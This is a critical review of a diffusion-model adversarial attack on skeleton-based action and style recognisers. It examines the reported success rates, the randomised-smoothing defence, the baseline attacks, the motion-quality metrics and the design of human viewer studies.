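Chang and colleagues tested their diffusion attack on 100STYLE, HDM05 and NTU60. On the first two they attacked four recognisers: the transformers STTFormer and SkateFormer, the graph network FR-Head, and a style classifier taken from a system that generates stylised motion. They compared their attack with SMART and three attacks designed for images (I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and MIG). Every attack could run for up to 2,000 rounds. The success rates on 100STYLE and HDM05 are all consistent with a test set of 279 motions, in which case each motion would change the rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

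### A recogniser that votes on noisy copies

All the victims had a defence called randomised smoothing. Zheng and colleagues had used a version in 2020 that also smoothed each motion over neighbouring frames. The standard form, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed mathematically, leaves out that step. It replaces a recogniser f with

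$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\right), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The defended recogniser labels several noisy copies of a motion and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the adversarial changes, so it tends to mask them. Because the vote uses a limited number of copies, a motion near the boundary between two actions can get different labels on different runs.

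The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right 67% of the time with σ at 0.25 and 44% with σ at 1.

The mathematical guarantee covers only small changes. If σ is 0.1 and 99% of a motion's noisy copies get the same label, it covers changes up to an l2 norm of 0.23. In a clip with 64 frames and 23 joints, moving every coordinate by 0.0035 (3.5 mm if the unit is metres) exceeds that limit. An attack can therefore succeed every time without contradicting the guarantee. Chang and colleagues do not report σ, the number of noisy copies or the defended recognisers' ordinary accuracy, so it is hard to tell how strong the defence was.

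### Results on motion-capture data

On 100STYLE, the diffusion attack had the best average on every measure. Lower is better for everything except success:

| Attack | Success | FID | Snap score | MMD | Bone variation | Foot skating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion attack | 100% | 19.62 | 16.39 | 0.012 | 3.06 | 0.079 |
| SMART | 34.23% | 206.35 | 111.31 | 0.064 | 3.96 | 0.159 |
| I-FGSM | 79.21% | 165.98 | 169.3 | 0.046 | 15.11 | 0.168 |
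| MIG | 69.34% | 193.65 | 276.28 | 0.056 | 24.07 | 0.235 |

MI-FGSM did almost exactly as well as I-FGSM. The diffusion attack's scores hardly depended on the victim model, with an FID between 18.9 and 20.3, while I-FGSM's ranged from 80 to 227. This makes sense because the diffusion attack's direction comes from a model of motion, and it uses the victim only to decide when to stop.

On HDM05, the diffusion attack succeeded 99.82% of the time, compared with 90.15% for I-FGSM and 72.85% for SMART. Its FID was 21.07, compared with 124.69 for I-FGSM and 144.99 for SMART. Its snap score was 184, compared with 1,285 for I-FGSM and 992 for SMART. The diffusion attack and SMART differed much less in bone variation (30.41 and 35.83) than in FID or snap score.

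Chang and colleagues conclude from the FID and MMD on 100STYLE that their motions are indistinguishable from real ones. But they report no scores for unaltered motions, and even two separate samples of real motions would not score exactly zero, so an FID of 19.62 could be close to the best possible value or well short of it. Their power spectra, which include a curve for real motions, are better evidence that the attack avoids making the body shake. At high frequencies, where a tremor would appear, the diffusion attack's average curve stays close to the real one, while the rivals' curves lie well above it.

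### Where the rivals did better

SkateFormer was the exception on 100STYLE. All four other attacks caused less foot skating against it than the diffusion attack, with SMART at 0.047 and the diffusion attack at 0.079. SMART also kept bone lengths steadier, with a variation of 1.60 compared with 2.99 on 100STYLE and 13.54 compared with 28.09 on HDM05. However, SMART fooled SkateFormer only 31.90% of the time on 100STYLE and 65.59% on HDM05.

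The results on NTU60 are less favourable to the diffusion attack:

| Attack | Success | FID | Snap score | Bone variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 95.07% | 3.73 | 398.99 | 40.33 |
| MIG | 93.10% | 8.10 | 412.59 | 44.25 |
| SMART | 67.57% | 432.67 | 403.91 | 36.94 |
| Diffusion attack | 100% | 10.50 | 395.78 | 39.93 |

I-FGSM, which has no terms for naturalness, had a much better FID than the diffusion attack at a fairly similar success rate. Their snap scores differ by less than 1%. Noise in the recordings may hide the damage I-FGSM does, as Chang and colleagues argue, but it does not explain why the diffusion attack's FID is nearly three times worse. The diffusion model may have reproduced the sensor noise imperfectly, or the attack may have changed the broad movement more than I-FGSM did.

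SMART's FID of 432.67 and MMD of 0.377 look like mistakes, perhaps in running the attack or in scoring it. No other attack had an MMD above 0.005. Chang and colleagues compute both metrics on acceleration, which SMART is designed to preserve, and SMART's snap score and bone variation on NTU60 are unremarkable.

### Attacking without consulting the victim

In a separate black-box test on 100STYLE, the rival attacks could not use the victim's gradient. Chang and colleagues instead generated each rival's motions on each of the other three recognisers and averaged the results. They also added TASAR, an attack designed for this setting. The diffusion attack finished without feedback, and the victim then labelled the resulting motion.

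| Attack | Success | FID | Snap score | Bone variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 41.67% | 221.27 | 68.18 | 10.64 |
| MIG | 64.88% | 295.32 | 339.51 | 53.69 |
| SMART | 41.76% | 202.67 | 64.18 | 5.03 |
| TASAR | 45.70% | 171.80 | 52.50 | 4.82 |
| Diffusion attack | 97.49% | 39.76 | 17.34 | 4.48 |

This test shows that the 100% in the main test was not just luck, because it checks the label only once, at the end, which leaves much less room for chance. In the main test, the attack showed the victim a new version in every round and stopped at the first wrong label. A recogniser that votes on random copies will sometimes give a wrong label by chance, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get one.

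The quality scores from this test are puzzling. The FID was about 60 for the style classifier and STTFormer but about 20 for SkateFormer and FR-Head, and the snap score was about twice as high for the first pair. The attack does not involve the victim until the end, so the quality of the motions should not depend on which recogniser receives them. Counting only successful attacks could not explain the gap, because nearly all the attacks succeeded. The recognisers' own code may prepare the data differently, or Chang and colleagues may have used different settings.

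A 97% success rate without any feedback also has a less worrying explanation. The attack pushes each motion towards a wrong label, so some motions may really have taken on the other style, and the recogniser's new labels for them would then be correct. The quality scores would not show this, because none of them compares a motion with its source.

### Averaging over the noise

Randomised smoothing can make a gradient attack look weaker than it is. If the attacker calculates the gradient from one noisy copy, the direction may work only for that copy. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises an evaluation of another randomised defence for this reason and recommends averaging over the randomness.

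The usual way to do so is expectation over transformation (EoT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced to make adversarial images survive changes such as a new viewing angle. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it to break randomised defences. For a recogniser that adds noise, the attacker draws K samples of the noise in each round and averages the gradients of the loss:

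$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\varepsilon),y)\right]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+\varepsilon_k),y)$$

The random parts of the gradients partly cancel, and what they have in common remains. Chang and colleagues added EoT to all four rivals and attacked the style classifier again:

| Attack | Success, without and with EoT | Snap score, without and with EoT | Bone variation, without and with EoT |
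|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 81.72%, 81.72% | 129.42, 117.48 | 10.96, 9.91 |
| MI-FGSM | 82.08%, 81.72% | 131.33, 116.92 | 11.16, 9.86 |
| MIG | 70.61%, 70.97% | 264.46, 281.46 | 23.22, 24.96 |
| SMART | 42.65%, 81.00% | 97.73, 341.36 | 4.00, 32.63 |

The diffusion attack needed no change because it uses no gradient from the victim. It had a success rate of 100% against the same classifier, with a snap score of 16.05 and a bone variation of 2.94.

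EoT removed about two-thirds of SMART's failures but made the motions much worse. Chang and colleagues explain that EoT gives SMART a more reliable direction without changing where it searches, so the extra success comes from larger distortions. This is plausible because, in SMART's loss, a pull towards a wrong label that is consistent from round to round can outweigh the terms that protect bone lengths and acceleration.

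I-FGSM did not improve, so noisy gradients were probably not its main limitation. It takes up to 2,000 small steps, each with fresh noise, which already averages out much of the randomness. A limit on displacement may have constrained it instead, but Chang and colleagues do not report the limit they used.

They also leave out K, the number of noise samples, which can matter a great deal. In *DRIFT* (2025), going from 5 to 20 samples cut a defended image classifier's accuracy by about 6 points when the attacker could make only tiny changes and by about 19 points when larger changes were allowed. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies another weakness of EoT, which is that it optimises against a defence's average behaviour even though each output depends on one random draw. A vote over many noisy copies would behave much like the average, so this weakness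 matters only if the recognisers voted on few copies.

### How strong the rivals were

Even without the EoT result, SMART showed signs of underperforming. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of an attack that a defence has confused but not truly defeated. One is that attacks without access to the victim's gradient do better than attacks with it. SMART fits this description. Its motions fooled all four victims more often when Chang and colleagues prepared them on other recognisers (41.76% on average) than when SMART attacked the victim directly (34.23%).

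Another symptom is that an attack fails to reach 100% success even with no limit on the size of its changes. SMART has no fixed limit and had 2,000 rounds, but its failure to reach 100% is weaker evidence because its perceptual loss still discourages large changes.

SMART rarely fails against undefended recognisers. *TASAR* reports success rates of 93 to 100% on three graph networks with NTU60, after only 200 rounds. *QCLR* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of at least 99.7% on recognisers that learn their features without labels.

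*QCLR*, published in October 2026, also shows that a low SMART success rate can be misleading. Its defence rounds every joint coordinate to the nearest 0.1 and replaces features inside the network with the nearest entries from a limited list. With only the feature replacement in place, SMART's success against one recogniser fell from 100% to 3.28%. APGD-DLR, a gradient attack designed to cope with such obstacles, still succeeded every time, so the replacement had weakened SMART without making the recogniser harder to fool. Chang and colleagues did not test an attack like APGD-DLR.

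They also left out BASAR and ISAAC-K, which, like the diffusion attack, need only the victim's labels. BASAR would have been an especially useful comparison because it also aims to keep its output among natural motions. The attacks compared with the diffusion attack in the main test all had more access to the victim, and those in the black-box test all worked by transfer.

### Comparing quality at different success rates

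When Wang and colleagues compared SMART with older attacks in 2021, they first adjusted the attacks to have similar success rates. Chang and colleagues did not, so the motions they scored came from attacks with success rates ranging from 29% to 100%.

This mismatch in success probably does not favour the diffusion attack in the averages on 100STYLE and HDM05. The rivals fooled fewer recognisers and had worse quality scores, and they would probably need to change the motions more to match its success. Better settings might still have improved both their success and their quality. The mismatch does matter for the comparison against SkateFormer, where SMART kept the bones steadier. To match the diffusion attack's success on 100STYLE, SMART would also have to fool the recogniser with the other two-thirds of the motions, and it might then lose this advantage.

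BASAR succeeds every time by design, which makes a fairer comparison easy. Chen and colleagues therefore judged their defence by how far BASAR had to distort the motions. On one recogniser with NTU60, the average change in bone length rose from 8.5% to 15.4% with the defence.

Failed attacks also make the averages harder to compare, because Chang and colleagues do not say whether they scored every attacked motion or only the successes. If they scored every motion, SMART's averages on 100STYLE mostly describe motions that went through 2,000 rounds without fooling the recogniser. If they scored only the successes, SMART's averages cover the third of the motions that were easiest to attack, while the diffusion attack's averages cover all of them.

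Failed attacks may account for much of I-FGSM's running time, and perhaps for much of the damage it did to the motions. I-FGSM took an average of 18.05 seconds per attack and 0.06 seconds per round, or about 300 rounds per attack. The diffusion attack took 1.72 seconds per attack and 0.07 seconds per round, or about 25 rounds. If a failed attack runs for all 2,000 rounds, a 15% failure rate would bring the average to 300 even if the other attacks succeeded almost immediately. I-FGSM failed 21% of the time on 100STYLE and 10% on HDM05.

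### Early and late timesteps

The attack normally draws its timesteps at random from 1 to 1,000. To find out which timesteps help, Chang and colleagues restricted it to the earliest or the latest ones. They also replaced the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a motion into a single latent and reconstructs it from there. The results are for the style classifier on 100STYLE:

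| Version | Success | FID | Snap score | Foot skating | Bone variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All timesteps | 100% | 18.91 | 16.05 | 0.075 | 2.94 |
| Timesteps 1 to 20 | 100% | 14.01 | 13.28 | 0.090 | 3.22 |
| Timesteps 980 to 1,000 | 100% | 26.14 | 30.37 | 0.050 | 1.62 |
| VAE | 96.06% | 198.00 | 1,058.08 | 0.083 | 214.75 |

Early timesteps gave the smoothest motion, and late ones gave the steadiest bones and feet. This fits how the diffusion model works, since it can correct a tremor only at early timesteps and acts on the overall movement at late ones. Chang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between naturalness and physical plausibility. Using the full range of timesteps is a compromise, and it does not give the best FID or snap score, the two measures on which the attack's lead is largest.

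The attack succeeded every time, even with timesteps 980 to 1,000. At these late timesteps, noise hides almost the whole motion, so the model's predictions depend mainly on the label. The attack therefore adds something close to the average difference between two styles, which changes slowly over time. That would explain why the bone lengths stay steady, though steady lengths aren't necessarily correct.

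The VAE's snap score was about eight times that of plain I-FGSM against the same classifier. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's single latent, which mixes fine detail with overall structure, whereas a diffusion model separates the two by timestep. They tested only one VAE, so a better one might distort the motion less. The foot-skating score barely changed even though the bones stretched a great deal, so this score can miss severe faults.

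### What the attacker needs

The diffusion attack needs labelled motions to train its model, and Chang and colleagues took them from the same datasets used for the victim models. The competing attacks had a similar advantage in the black-box test because their surrogate models were trained on the same data. An outsider attacking a deployed system might first have to collect and label motions, possibly with a different camera or set of joints.

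Training on the same data may also have improved the quality scores. The diffusion model learns how motions in a dataset are distributed, and FID and MMD give better scores to motions that match that distribution. Training the diffusion model on one dataset and attacking a recogniser trained on another would be a harder test of the attack's success and motion quality.

No independent replication of the attack or published reply to it appears to have come out between June and early December 2026. Chen and colleagues, whose team includes researchers behind SMART and BASAR, tested their October defence against those two attacks but did not test or cite the diffusion attack. Testing the diffusion attack against this defence would be informative because the defence rounds the coordinates, which erases small changes however smooth they are. With the full defence in place, BASAR had to move the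 joints about four times as far to fool one recogniser on NTU60.

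## What human viewers can and cannot confirm: realistic motion and unchanged meaning

The diffusion attack's motions scored well for smoothness and for resemblance to real data, but neither kind of score measures whether a wave is still recognisable as a wave after the attack. Researchers have to ask viewers, and what they learn depends on whether they ask if a motion looks real, if it differs from its source, or if it still shows the same action.

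Whether a motion looks real, whether it shows the same action as the original, and whether it differs visibly from the original are separate judgements, and they can disagree. A wave with a trembling wrist is still a wave but doesn't look real. If the same person waves twice, both recordings look real and show a wave, but they differ. A recorded kick looks real but shows a different action.

The comparison with the source is the most demanding of the three. If viewers can't tell an attacked motion from its source even side by side, it must look as real as the source and show the same action. SMART is designed to meet this standard, so when it succeeds it also preserves the meaning. The diffusion attack is designed to produce motion that looks real on its own, so the result may show a different action.

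### What each design measures

| Task for the viewer | What it measures | Result of guessing | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one motion from 1 to 5 | Whether it looks real | No fixed value, so unaltered motions must serve as a baseline | People use the scale differently |
| Choose the more natural of two motions | Which looks more real | 50% if viewers must choose | Both may look bad |
| Pick suspects from a mixed batch | Whether a motion looks real among others | Depends on the batch and the number of picks | Obvious fakes distract from subtle ones |
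| Compare a motion with its source | Whether it differs | Depends on how often a viewer says "different" | Unsure viewers may say "same" |
| Choose between two labels | Which action it shows | 50% | Viewers who see neither action must still pick one |

Instructions also affect what viewers notice. Wang and colleagues told their viewers the purpose of the study and gave them practice runs, so the viewers knew what to look for. In the comparison with the source, they told viewers that the motion on the right "might be different from the left" and asked whether it looked different. People who see an attacked motion without such a warning would probably notice less.

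Results from that comparison are easy to misread, because a viewer who is unsure can answer either way. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates the ability to see a difference from the habit of reporting one:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of attacked motions that viewers call different, F is the share of identical pairs they call different, and z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A d′ of zero means viewers can't see the attack.

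For SMART, viewers called 81.9% of attacked motions unchanged, so H is 18.1%. Wang and colleagues report that most viewers were right about nearly all the identical pairs, but they don't give the average, so F is unknown. If F was 2%, d′ is about 1.1, and viewers who had to choose which of two motions was the attacked version and which was the source would be right about 79% of the time. If F was 10%, d′ is 0.37 and they would be right only 60% of the time. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that all the attacks are equally visible. Still, viewers could produce the same 81.9% whether they detect the attack fairly well or barely at all.

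Making viewers choose stops them from answering "same" out of habit, but they can still misunderstand the task. In the online study of ISAAC-K, viewers picked the real motion 32% of the time, well below chance.

Choosing between two labels is the only one of these tasks that directly tests whether a motion has kept its meaning. Wang and colleagues point out that it also checks whether people can recognise actions from skeletons, because people who could not would answer at random. The task works best with unaltered motions mixed in, since people disagree about how to label those too.

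### Picking suspects from a batch

To test the diffusion attack, Chang and colleagues recruited volunteers without visual impairments, from varied backgrounds and balanced by gender. They showed the volunteers batches of motions with the same label, some unaltered and some attacked. The volunteers picked the motions they thought most likely to have been attacked, with no time limit. Chang and colleagues report that people found the diffusion attack the hardest to perceive of the attacks compared. They present the results in a chart and give no percentages in the text.

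Someone who monitors skeletons would not normally have the original recording, so judging a mixed batch is closer to their task than comparing a motion with its source. The mixed batch also tests Chang and colleagues' claim that their attack's motions pass as real.

But the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many motions each batch contained, how many were attacked and how many the volunteers picked. If a batch has ten motions, five of them attacked, a cautious volunteer who picks only one, correctly, finds 20% of the attacked motions. A volunteer who picks two at random also finds 20% on average. Their detection rates are the same even though the first can see at least some attacks and the second may see none. Reporting how often volunteers wrongly picked unaltered motions would separate the two cases.

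It is also unclear what the volunteers compared. According to the text, the batches contained unaltered motions and motions from the diffusion attack, but the chart also covers other attacks. The comparison is reasonably fair if each attack had its own batches. But if one batch mixed several attacks, the shakiest motions would have drawn the volunteers' suspicion, and a smoother motion could have escaped notice just because worse ones surrounded it.

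Chang and colleagues do not report the number of volunteers, the dataset, the recogniser under attack or any measure of uncertainty. Their result therefore supports a ranking of the attacks, but the size of the difference between them is unknown. Chang's thesis gives the same account of the study and also omits these details.

An earlier chapter of the thesis describes a fuller study of a different system, which generates motions in a chosen style. In that study, 71 participants saw motions in random order, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated each motion's visual quality and how well it matched its intended action and style. The volunteers in the attack study did not judge action or style, so their answers show at most that the motions looked real.

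### When the recogniser's new label is right

This gap matters because the diffusion attack pushes each motion towards a wrong label. A waving motion pushed far enough towards natural kicks eventually becomes a kick, and a recogniser that then labels it "kick" is correct. Chang and colleagues even describe their strategy as producing a motion that "corresponds with" the wrong label while preserving the quality of the source.

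Whether an attack has exposed an error depends on what people see as well as on what the recogniser says:

| | Recogniser keeps the original label | Recogniser changes to the new label |
|---|---|---|
| People still see the original action | Correct | Error |
| People now see the new action | Error | Correct |

The success rate counts everything in the right-hand column, including the cases in which the recogniser is correct.

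The error in the bottom left is less familiar. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call inputs that cause it invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier fails to respond to a change that matters. They made small changes to images of handwritten digits, within limits that some classifiers could provably withstand. People who labelled the altered images saw a different digit, but the classifiers kept their original answers. The researchers also found that defending a classifier against ordinary adversarial examples made it more prone to this error.

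Their result shows that keeping the change to a motion small doesn't guarantee that its meaning stays the same. This also matters for adversarial training, which gives each attacked motion the label of its source. If some of the attacked waves have become kicks, the recogniser would learn to label kicks as waves.

Real changes of style may explain the diffusion attack's high success in the black-box test. Even attacks with less freedom to alter a motion have blurred its meaning. BASAR, for example, pulls every motion back towards its source, yet viewers often agreed with the recogniser's label for its attacks against SGN.

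Researchers could run one check without viewers by counting how often the recogniser's new label is the one the attack steered towards. On 100STYLE there are 99 wrong labels, so if the recogniser's errors were unrelated to the steering and spread evenly, about 1% of its new labels would match the chosen one. A much higher share would suggest that the motions had taken on features of the chosen style. It would not prove that people saw that style, because those features might be ones that only recognisers respond to. Chang and colleagues do not report the share.

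### Styles of walking

The objection is strongest for 100STYLE, whose labels are styles of walking and similar movement. Two styles can differ by as little as the angle of the back or the way the arms swing, and one can change gradually into the other while still looking natural. Sitting down cannot be changed into throwing a ball so easily.

Suppose one style is an upright walk and another leans to the left. An attack that tilts a 50 cm trunk by 10 degrees moves the shoulders about 9 cm sideways. If the tilt is constant throughout the clip, it adds no acceleration or snap and leaves every bone the same length. The motion still looks like a real person walking, but it now fits the description "leaning left". The change might not show up in the snap or bone-length scores, and a volunteer looking for signs of tampering could miss it. Diao and colleagues note that coordinated changes to all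 the joints can be harder to perceive even when they are relatively large, and changes of style are usually coordinated in this way.

In the thesis, Chang defines style as variation in how someone performs an action while the action stays the same. On this account, an attack aims to use such variation to fool the recogniser while people still see the original action. That makes sense when the labels are actions, since a recogniser has failed if it misses a fall because of the person's unusual style. In the 100STYLE experiments, however, the labels are the styles. An attack that turned a proud walk into a depressed one would follow the thesis's rule, because the person is still walking, but it would also change the correct label.

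### Why the new label may still be wrong

The attack normally stops as soon as the recogniser changes its answer, after about 25 rounds on average. A recogniser may stop labelling a motion as a wave before people would. In that case, the attacked motion may contain only a trace of the new action, and most people would still see a wave. SMART's viewers chose the original label 93% of the time, so recognisers do make this kind of mistake.

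This reply doesn't cover the black-box test, which had no early stop to protect the original meaning. The FID was also about twice as high there as in the main test, although either damage to the motion or a change of style could worsen the score.

Chang and colleagues also plot the changes in acceleration for one motion. Their attack made smaller and steadier changes than SMART did. This suggests that the motion stayed close to its source, but a constant lean would not show up on such a chart. Chang and colleagues could easily report how far each joint moved, which would be more informative.

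The HDM05 results are harder to explain with this objection. The labels in HDM05 are actions, many of them very different from one another, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. It seems unlikely that nearly every motion turned into a different action in a few dozen small steps. However, some HDM05 actions resemble each other, and an attack that succeeds with any wrong label can end on a similar action.

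The viewer study also gives some indirect evidence that the attacked motions kept their meaning. All the motions in a batch had the same label, presumably that of the source. In a batch of waves, a kick would stand out, so if volunteers couldn't find the attacked motions, most of those motions probably still looked like waves. This reasoning is weaker for walking styles, because volunteers looking for tampering may have ignored a walker who leaned a little further than the others, particularly if nobody had told them which style to expect.

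On this evidence, the attack probably causes many real errors on HDM05. On 100STYLE, the 100% success rate could include many correct answers, and Chang and colleagues report nothing that shows how many.

A fairly inexpensive study could test whether attacked motions keep their meaning for human viewers. Viewers would see one motion at a time, without the original for comparison, and choose between the original label, the recogniser's new label, "both" and "neither". Half the motions would be unaltered to provide a baseline, because many people would struggle to name the styles in 100STYLE even in a clean recording. Before the test, viewers could watch examples of the two styles. If they chose the original label for 90% of unaltered motions and 80% of attacked ones, about 200 independent judgements for each type of motion would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The study would need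 more judgements if each person judged many motions, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Researchers could then report a second success rate, which counts only the motions that fooled the recogniser and that most viewers still gave the original label. This rate would probably be a little lower than the published one for SMART and BASAR, and could be much lower for the diffusion attack on 100STYLE.

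### How well automatic scores agree with people

Studies with viewers are slow and expensive, so researchers would like a score that predicts viewers' judgements. Those who generate motion from written descriptions have tested such scores more thoroughly than those who attack recognisers.

Voas, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?*, compared common automated scores with people's ratings of generated motions. None of the scores correlated even moderately with ratings of individual motions, but some, including plain distance from a reference motion, correlated well with average ratings of whole systems. They also trained a new score, MoBERT, which correlated strongly with ratings of individual motions.

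A score that is only weakly related to quality will often rank two individual motions wrongly. Averaging the score over a thousand motions from each system largely cancels these errors, so the better system scores higher. The score can therefore be good enough to compare attacks and still be useless for deciding whether one particular motion would fool a viewer.

Plain distance performed well in the comparison by Voas and colleagues, which counts against Chang and colleagues' rejection of comparisons with a source motion as a measure of naturalness. But the systems in that comparison were not designed to fool a recogniser. An attack can keep distances small and still make the body shake, so distance may be a much less reliable measure for attacks.

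In *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 50,000 human preferences between pairs of generated motions and trained a model, MotionCritic, to predict them. Its predictions matched people's choices about 85% of the time on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They found that distances from a reference, simple rules and distributional scores matched human preferences less well.

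A learned score like MotionCritic would be a useful addition to tests of attacks, but it has two weaknesses. It was trained on the faults of motion generators, which may not include the fine tremor of a gradient attack. It is also a neural network, so an attacker could try to fool it along with the recogniser. Researchers would have to keep the score out of the attack and check it against viewers' judgements from time to time.

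### A viewer test for the snap score

Neither Chang and colleagues' journal paper nor Chang's thesis reports a comparison between the snap score and people's ratings. In the thesis, Chang renames the snap score a smoothness score, drops most of the argument about muscles, and prints a formula that averages the magnitude of snap, which corrects the main fault in the journal's formula. In the final chapter, Chang lists better agreement with human perception as future work and suggests learning from people's preferences or from recordings of brain activity.

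The diffusion attack did best both on the snap score on 100STYLE and in the viewer study. This is weak support for the score, since with five attacks, a meaningless score would have the same winner as the viewer study one time in five. Matching the viewers' ranking of all five attacks would be stronger support, because that would happen by chance only one time in 120.

Research on animation gives some reason to expect viewers and the snap score to disagree. Reitsma and Pollard's viewers noticed added accelerations more than added decelerations, and errors in a jump's horizontal speed more easily than errors in its vertical speed. The snap score can't reflect either difference, because it treats all directions alike and stays the same when a motion is played backwards, which turns accelerations into decelerations. Their experiments covered only jumps, so these differences may not apply to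 a wave or a walk.

A proper test would show people two motions of the same action and ask which looks more natural, without allowing ties. Researchers would count how often people preferred the motion with less snap. Guessing would give 50%, and the realistic maximum is the rate at which two people agree. Researchers should test simpler scores, such as average acceleration, the same way, because snap is worth using only if it predicts people's choices better.

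The test would be more informative if the pairs were hard to judge. Almost any measure of smoothness would correctly rate a clean motion above one that shakes badly. Harder pairs would compare a real jump with one whose take-off has been smoothed away, or a quick natural reach with a slow one that has a slight tremor. In these pairs, the motion with less snap may be the less natural one. The motions should also come from clean recordings at a single frame rate.

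### If nobody is watching

All of these tests assume that someone might look at the skeletons. Chang and colleagues mention human supervisors who would notice added noise, but they don't describe a system in which supervisors watch skeletons. In many systems, the data would go straight from the camera software to the recogniser, and a person would see at most the label.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to research on adversarial examples in general. They argued that researchers had adopted tiny changes as a standard without asking what real attackers need. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which an attacker needed an altered input that people could not tell from the original.

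One proposal sorts attacks by what the attacker is free to do. Some attackers must make a change that nobody can detect, some must preserve the content, some only have to avoid suspicion, and others can submit anything. The first three categories correspond closely to the questions about skeletons, which are whether a viewer can detect the change by comparing the motion with its source, whether the action is still the same, and whether the motion looks real.

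If nobody watches and nothing checks the data, a subtle attack adds nothing to the threat. The attacker who intercepts skeletons in *Bones of Contention*, for example, could substitute an old recording instead.

Naturalness matters if a person or a program checks the skeletons. A care home might keep skeletons instead of video for privacy, so staff reviewing an incident would see only the skeletons. A program could reject motions with too much power at high frequencies, which would catch many of the gradient attacks. In either case the attacked motion has to look real, but it does not have to match the source, which the checker has never seen. This situation suits the diffusion attack best.

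Video of the same event would allow a stricter check, since it could show the person upright while the skeleton leaned left. To pass this check, the attacker needs a motion close to the source, which SMART and BASAR try to produce. The batch test that Chang and colleagues used would be a poor measure of the risk in this case.

Developers also attack their own recognisers to find out what they have failed to learn. These attacks don't need to deceive a human viewer, so a slightly unnatural motion can still reveal a weakness, particularly if real sensors produce similar noise. But the developer does need to know that the original label is still correct, because otherwise they can't tell whether the recogniser's new answer is wrong.
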